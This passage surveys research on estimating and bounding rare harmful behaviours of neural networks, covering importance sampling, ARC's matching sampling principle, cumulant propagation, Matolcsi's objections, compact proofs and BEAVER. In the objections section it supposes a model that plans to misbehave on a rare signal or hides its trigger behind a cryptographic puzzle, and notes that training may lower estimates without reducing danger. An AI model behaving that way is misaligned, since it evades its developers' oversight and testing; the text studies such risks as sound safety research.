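The constant guess represents plain sampling, which would almost never find an input that triggers the behaviour. Importance sampling did best at every model size. Of the importance sampling methods, ITGIS had the lowest loss on the one-layer model and MHIS had the lowest on the two larger ones, probably because interactions between tokens matter more in larger models.

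Even the best method was not very accurate. A loss of 1.48 is what results if every estimate is about 11 times too high or 3.8 times too low. Accuracy also varied between input distributions. On the four-layer model, MHIS had a loss of 0.55 for prompts that follow a fixed pattern ("A for …, R for …"), but 2.30 for strings of capitalised words from Python code, where the constant guess had a loss of 2.49.

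These scores may also overstate how well the methods work. An estimate of 0 has an infinite loss, so Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true rates of the other targets in the same test. Nobody can fit such a formula for behaviours too rare to measure, because their true rates are unknown. The behaviours that worry developers also involve long answers or sequences of actions, whereas a simple filter could block a single unwanted token.

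*Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, which Wu and Hilton worked on at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), mentions more advanced sampling methods that might have beaten both ITGIS and MHIS. Wu and Hilton did not try these methods because they were more interested in extrapolation. Training a model to lower an importance-sampling estimate amounts to ordinary adversarial training, since it uses the triggers that the search finds. An extrapolated estimate could in principle help developers reduce a behaviour when nobody can find a trigger for it.

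### The matching sampling principle

In 2025 the Alignment Research Center proposed a general conjecture about such estimates, the matching sampling principle. According to the conjecture, every type of network has an estimator that reads the network's weights and a short explanation of their structure, and then estimates the average output at least as well as sampling does at the same cost. For any tolerance ε, the estimator has to meet three conditions:

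1. Its running time is at most a constant times the time for 1/ε² runs of the network.
2. Its mean squared error is at most ε² times the variance of the network's output, which is what averaging 1/ε² random runs would achieve.
3. It is "mechanistic", meaning that it deduces the average from the network's structure instead of generalising from examples.

If the network outputs 1 for the behaviour and 0 otherwise, its average output is the rate. The explanation can be about as long as the list of weights, and people don't need to understand it. The full version gives the network an extra input, called the context, to prevent the explanation from simply stating the answer. The explanation can't depend on the context, and the error only has to be small on average over random contexts.

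ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but illustrates the idea with a network that outputs 1 on each of the hundred n-bit inputs an estimator tries. Sampling would estimate the average output as 1. A mechanistic estimator whose explanation suggests an average of 0 would correct for only those hundred inputs and return 100/2ⁿ, because its explanation gives no reason to expect a 1 on the other inputs.

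ARC expects such an estimator to do at least as well as sampling, and another example shows why. Suppose a circuit has 100 input bits but its output depends only on the first ten, and it outputs 1 for 49 percent of their 1,024 settings. Sampling needs about 10,000 runs to tell this rate from 50 percent. Given an explanation that the other 90 bits have no effect, the estimator can run the circuit once for each of the 1,024 settings and get the exact rate.

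Matching the accuracy of sampling is not enough for rare behaviours. If a behaviour has rate p, an estimator that always returns 0 has a squared error of p², while sampling with N runs has an expected squared error of p(1 − p)/N. Always returning 0 therefore satisfies the accuracy condition whenever p is below about 1/N. ARC hopes that an estimator able to match sampling on every network will do far better on networks with a lot of structure, such as trained ones. It has not proved the conjecture or shown that the conjecture would imply this improvement.

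The explanation must also be possible to find. In another version of the principle, a second algorithm tracks training and builds the explanation alongside the weights, in about the same time as training takes. That would roughly double the compute needed, which ARC considers a small sacrifice for avoiding a catastrophe.

### Cumulant propagation

ARC has made the most progress on networks with random weights, where no explanation is needed. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) study fully connected networks (multilayer perceptrons, or MLPs) whose inputs follow a Gaussian distribution. Their method passes a description of the whole input distribution from layer to layer, without running the network on any input.

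The description consists of cumulants. The first-order cumulants of a layer are the means of its units, and the second-order ones are their variances and covariances. Cumulants of third and higher order measure how the distribution differs from a Gaussian one, for which they are all 0. The method tracks cumulants up to a chosen order K, as follows:

1. Start with the cumulants of the inputs. Each input has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and all the other cumulants are 0.
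2. Compute the cumulants of the weighted sums in the next layer. This step adds no error, because cumulants follow simple rules when variables are multiplied by constants and added.
3. Approximate the activation function, such as ReLU, by a polynomial that fits it well where the weighted sums usually lie. Use the polynomial to estimate the cumulants of the layer's outputs.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each layer, and return the estimated mean of the final output.

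Means and variances alone are a poor guide to rare events. For example, if x follows a standard Gaussian distribution, relu(x) exceeds 3 with probability 0.00135, the same as x. relu(x) has mean 0.399 and standard deviation 0.584, but a Gaussian variable with the same mean and standard deviation exceeds 3 with probability 0.0000042, which is about 320 times too low. In a wide network, each weighted sum combines many units, which usually brings it much closer to a Gaussian. The higher cumulants correct part of the remaining difference.

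The number of cumulants grows quickly with the order. A layer of 256 units has 65,536 pairs and nearly 17 million triples. Wu and colleagues reduce the work by storing the highest-order cumulants in a more compact form. They also had to separately treat cumulants in which the same unit appears more than once, because these do not shrink as the network gets wider. In tests without this and one other adjustment, the method's error did not fall as the network got wider.

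For a network of width n and fixed depth, sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε² to reach a mean squared error of about ε². Wu and colleagues prove that their best method takes time proportional to n/ε², so it is n times faster, up to a constant. The proof assumes polynomial activation functions and an ε² that shrinks at least as fast as 1/n². In experiments on ReLU networks of width 256 with two hidden layers, the best versions were about 1,000 times more efficient than sampling. With four hidden layers, they were 10 to 100 times more efficient. With eight, they did worse than sampling once K reached 4.

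To test the method on rare events, Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU layer with units that output 1 if their weighted sum exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, so the average output is a probability. They used networks with four hidden layers and set K = 3, at which the method took about as much arithmetic as N = 5,695 random runs. At probabilities 100 times smaller than 1/N, or about 1.8 × 10⁻⁶, the relative error was under 30 percent. Plain sampling would need about 6.3 million runs for that accuracy, 1,100 times as many. The method outperformed every alternative in the test until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times smaller than 1/N.

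The accuracy is an average over networks with random weights, so it gives no bound for any particular network. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* adds that the method often takes longer to run than sampling, despite doing less arithmetic, because nobody has yet optimised the program for hardware.

The largest gap is between random networks and trained ones. Training can make particular high-order cumulants important, which the method would drop. ARC suspects that an estimator could handle this with extra advice about which cumulants to track, updated after every training step, but has no algorithm for producing that advice. Wu and colleagues list other open problems, including very deep networks, narrow networks, and inputs from a distribution that can only be sampled. Their networks also have no attention layers, so extending the method to transformers would need further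 work even with random weights.

### Objections to the programme

David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, has published a detailed critique, and ARC recommends his posts to readers who want to understand the objections. He calls estimating such low probabilities well "an extremely hard, potentially impossible problem". His test case is to estimate how likely ChatGPT is, when given ten random words from a dictionary, to write at least 100 words that end with a threat to kill the user. A conversation could reach that ending in so many unlikely ways that he doesn't see how anyone could add up their probabilities. If the model can search the internet, the probability also depends on what it finds there.

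Another objection is that the probability of a behaviour depends on the input distribution, here how people write prompts, which analysing the model's weights may not reveal. Suppose a model misbehaves only when a prompt is extremely untrue, extremely unnecessary and extremely unkind, and each property appears in two of 10,000 sampled prompts. If the properties are independent, all three occur together with probability 8 × 10⁻¹². If they always occur together, the probability is 2 × 10⁻⁴, which is 25 million times higher.

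According to Matolcsi, ARC usually replies that an estimate only has to reflect what the model itself "knows" about such correlations. For example, a model that plans to misbehave on a rare signal would need some idea of how often the signal occurs. Matolcsi writes that after a year at ARC he still could not explain what this standard means. He argues that if it means extracting a probability the model uses in its planning, it is the older problem of finding out what a model believes when it may not answer honestly.

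ARC's researchers have since clarified that they expect to be able to explain everything that happens inside a purely computational system, and to take facts as given only if they come from data with an unknown distribution. Wu and colleagues point out that this is bold, because it would mean that one could estimate how often one chess program beats another by reasoning about their strategies, without playing any games. The objection about prompts remains, and ARC's researchers accept that any realistic application would involve data from the outside world.

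Matolcsi also counts Wu and Hilton's experiments as a negative result for ARC, because QLD, the method based on ARC's ideas, did worse than importance sampling. The later 2026 results show that a mechanistic estimator can beat sampling by a wide margin, at least for random networks. But for language models, importance sampling remains ahead in the only direct comparison.

ARC plans to estimate how often a model will cause a catastrophe and then train the model until the estimate is acceptably low. Matolcsi warns that training against an unreliable estimate may lower the estimate without reducing the danger. He adds that if a model's only trigger is the solution to a cryptographic puzzle, the trigger's probability under any test distribution is so small that the training signal would be too weak to distinguish from noise.

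### Proofs about all the inputs of a small transformer

Unlike these estimates, a proof gives a sound bound. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) proves that small transformers whose task is to output the largest of a few numbers reach at least a certain accuracy over all their inputs. The simplest proof runs the model on every input, and shorter proofs use an understanding of how the model works to cover many inputs at once.

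The following example shows how such a proof counts inputs. Suppose a model reads four numbers from 0 to 63, so it has 64⁴, or 16,777,216, possible inputs. Suppose also that an analysis of its weights proves that it answers correctly whenever the largest number exceeds each of the other three by at least 2. If the largest number is m, each of the others can take m − 1 values, and the largest can be in any of four positions. The number of inputs covered is therefore

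4 × (1³ + 2³ + … + 62³) = 15,256,836.

The accuracy under the uniform distribution is then at least 90.9 percent. The proof doesn't cover the remaining 9.1 percent of inputs, so they count as errors, although the model may answer most or all of them correctly.

This is a sound bound on a rate over inputs, like the bounds from relaxed decision diagrams, but it is far too loose for rare failures. To prove a failure rate below 10⁻⁹ for this model, the analysis would have to prove it correct on every input, since a single error gives a rate of 6 × 10⁻⁸. The compact proofs also become looser when they bound the effect of parts of the model that have no known structure. This looseness adds up through the calculation, and larger models have more such parts.

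### Bounds on the answers to one prompt

One can also fix the prompt and bound the probability of a behaviour over the model's random choices, as the verifier described in *BEAVER* (2025) does. At each step, a language model computes a probability for every possible next token, so a program can explore the tree of possible answers and calculate the exact probability of each branch.

The method applies to rules that, once broken, stay broken however the answer continues, such as a ban on a certain word. Suppose the first token ends the answer acceptably with probability 0.90, breaks the rule with probability 0.02, and leaves the answer unfinished with probability 0.08. The probability of a violation is then between 0.02 and 0.10. If exploring the unfinished answers divides their 0.08 into 0.04 for acceptable answers, 0.02 for violations and 0.02 for answers that are still unfinished, the bounds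 tighten to 0.04 and 0.06.

The unfinished branches have the same role as the undecided boxes for ReLU networks, so the bounds hold no matter when the program stops. The method works for large models because the program needs only the next-token probabilities and does not have to analyse the weights.

Long answers make the bounds much harder to tighten. If the most likely next token always has a probability of 0.9, no answer of 100 tokens has a probability above 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 2.7 × 10⁻⁵. When violations are very rare, nearly all the probability belongs to acceptable answers, and the program has to follow each of those to its end. It would need at least 37,000 complete answers to account for nearly all the probability, and usually far more, because most answers are much less likely than the most likely one.

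For a single prompt, *BEAVER* bounds the share of the model's possible random strings that lead to a violation. The compact proofs and the methods that Wu and Hilton tested switch the randomness off and measure the share of prompts instead. Averaging *BEAVER*'s upper limits over a list of 1,000 prompts gives a sound bound for a user who picks one of them at random, but that bound does not cover any of the other 10⁴⁷⁰ or so prompts.
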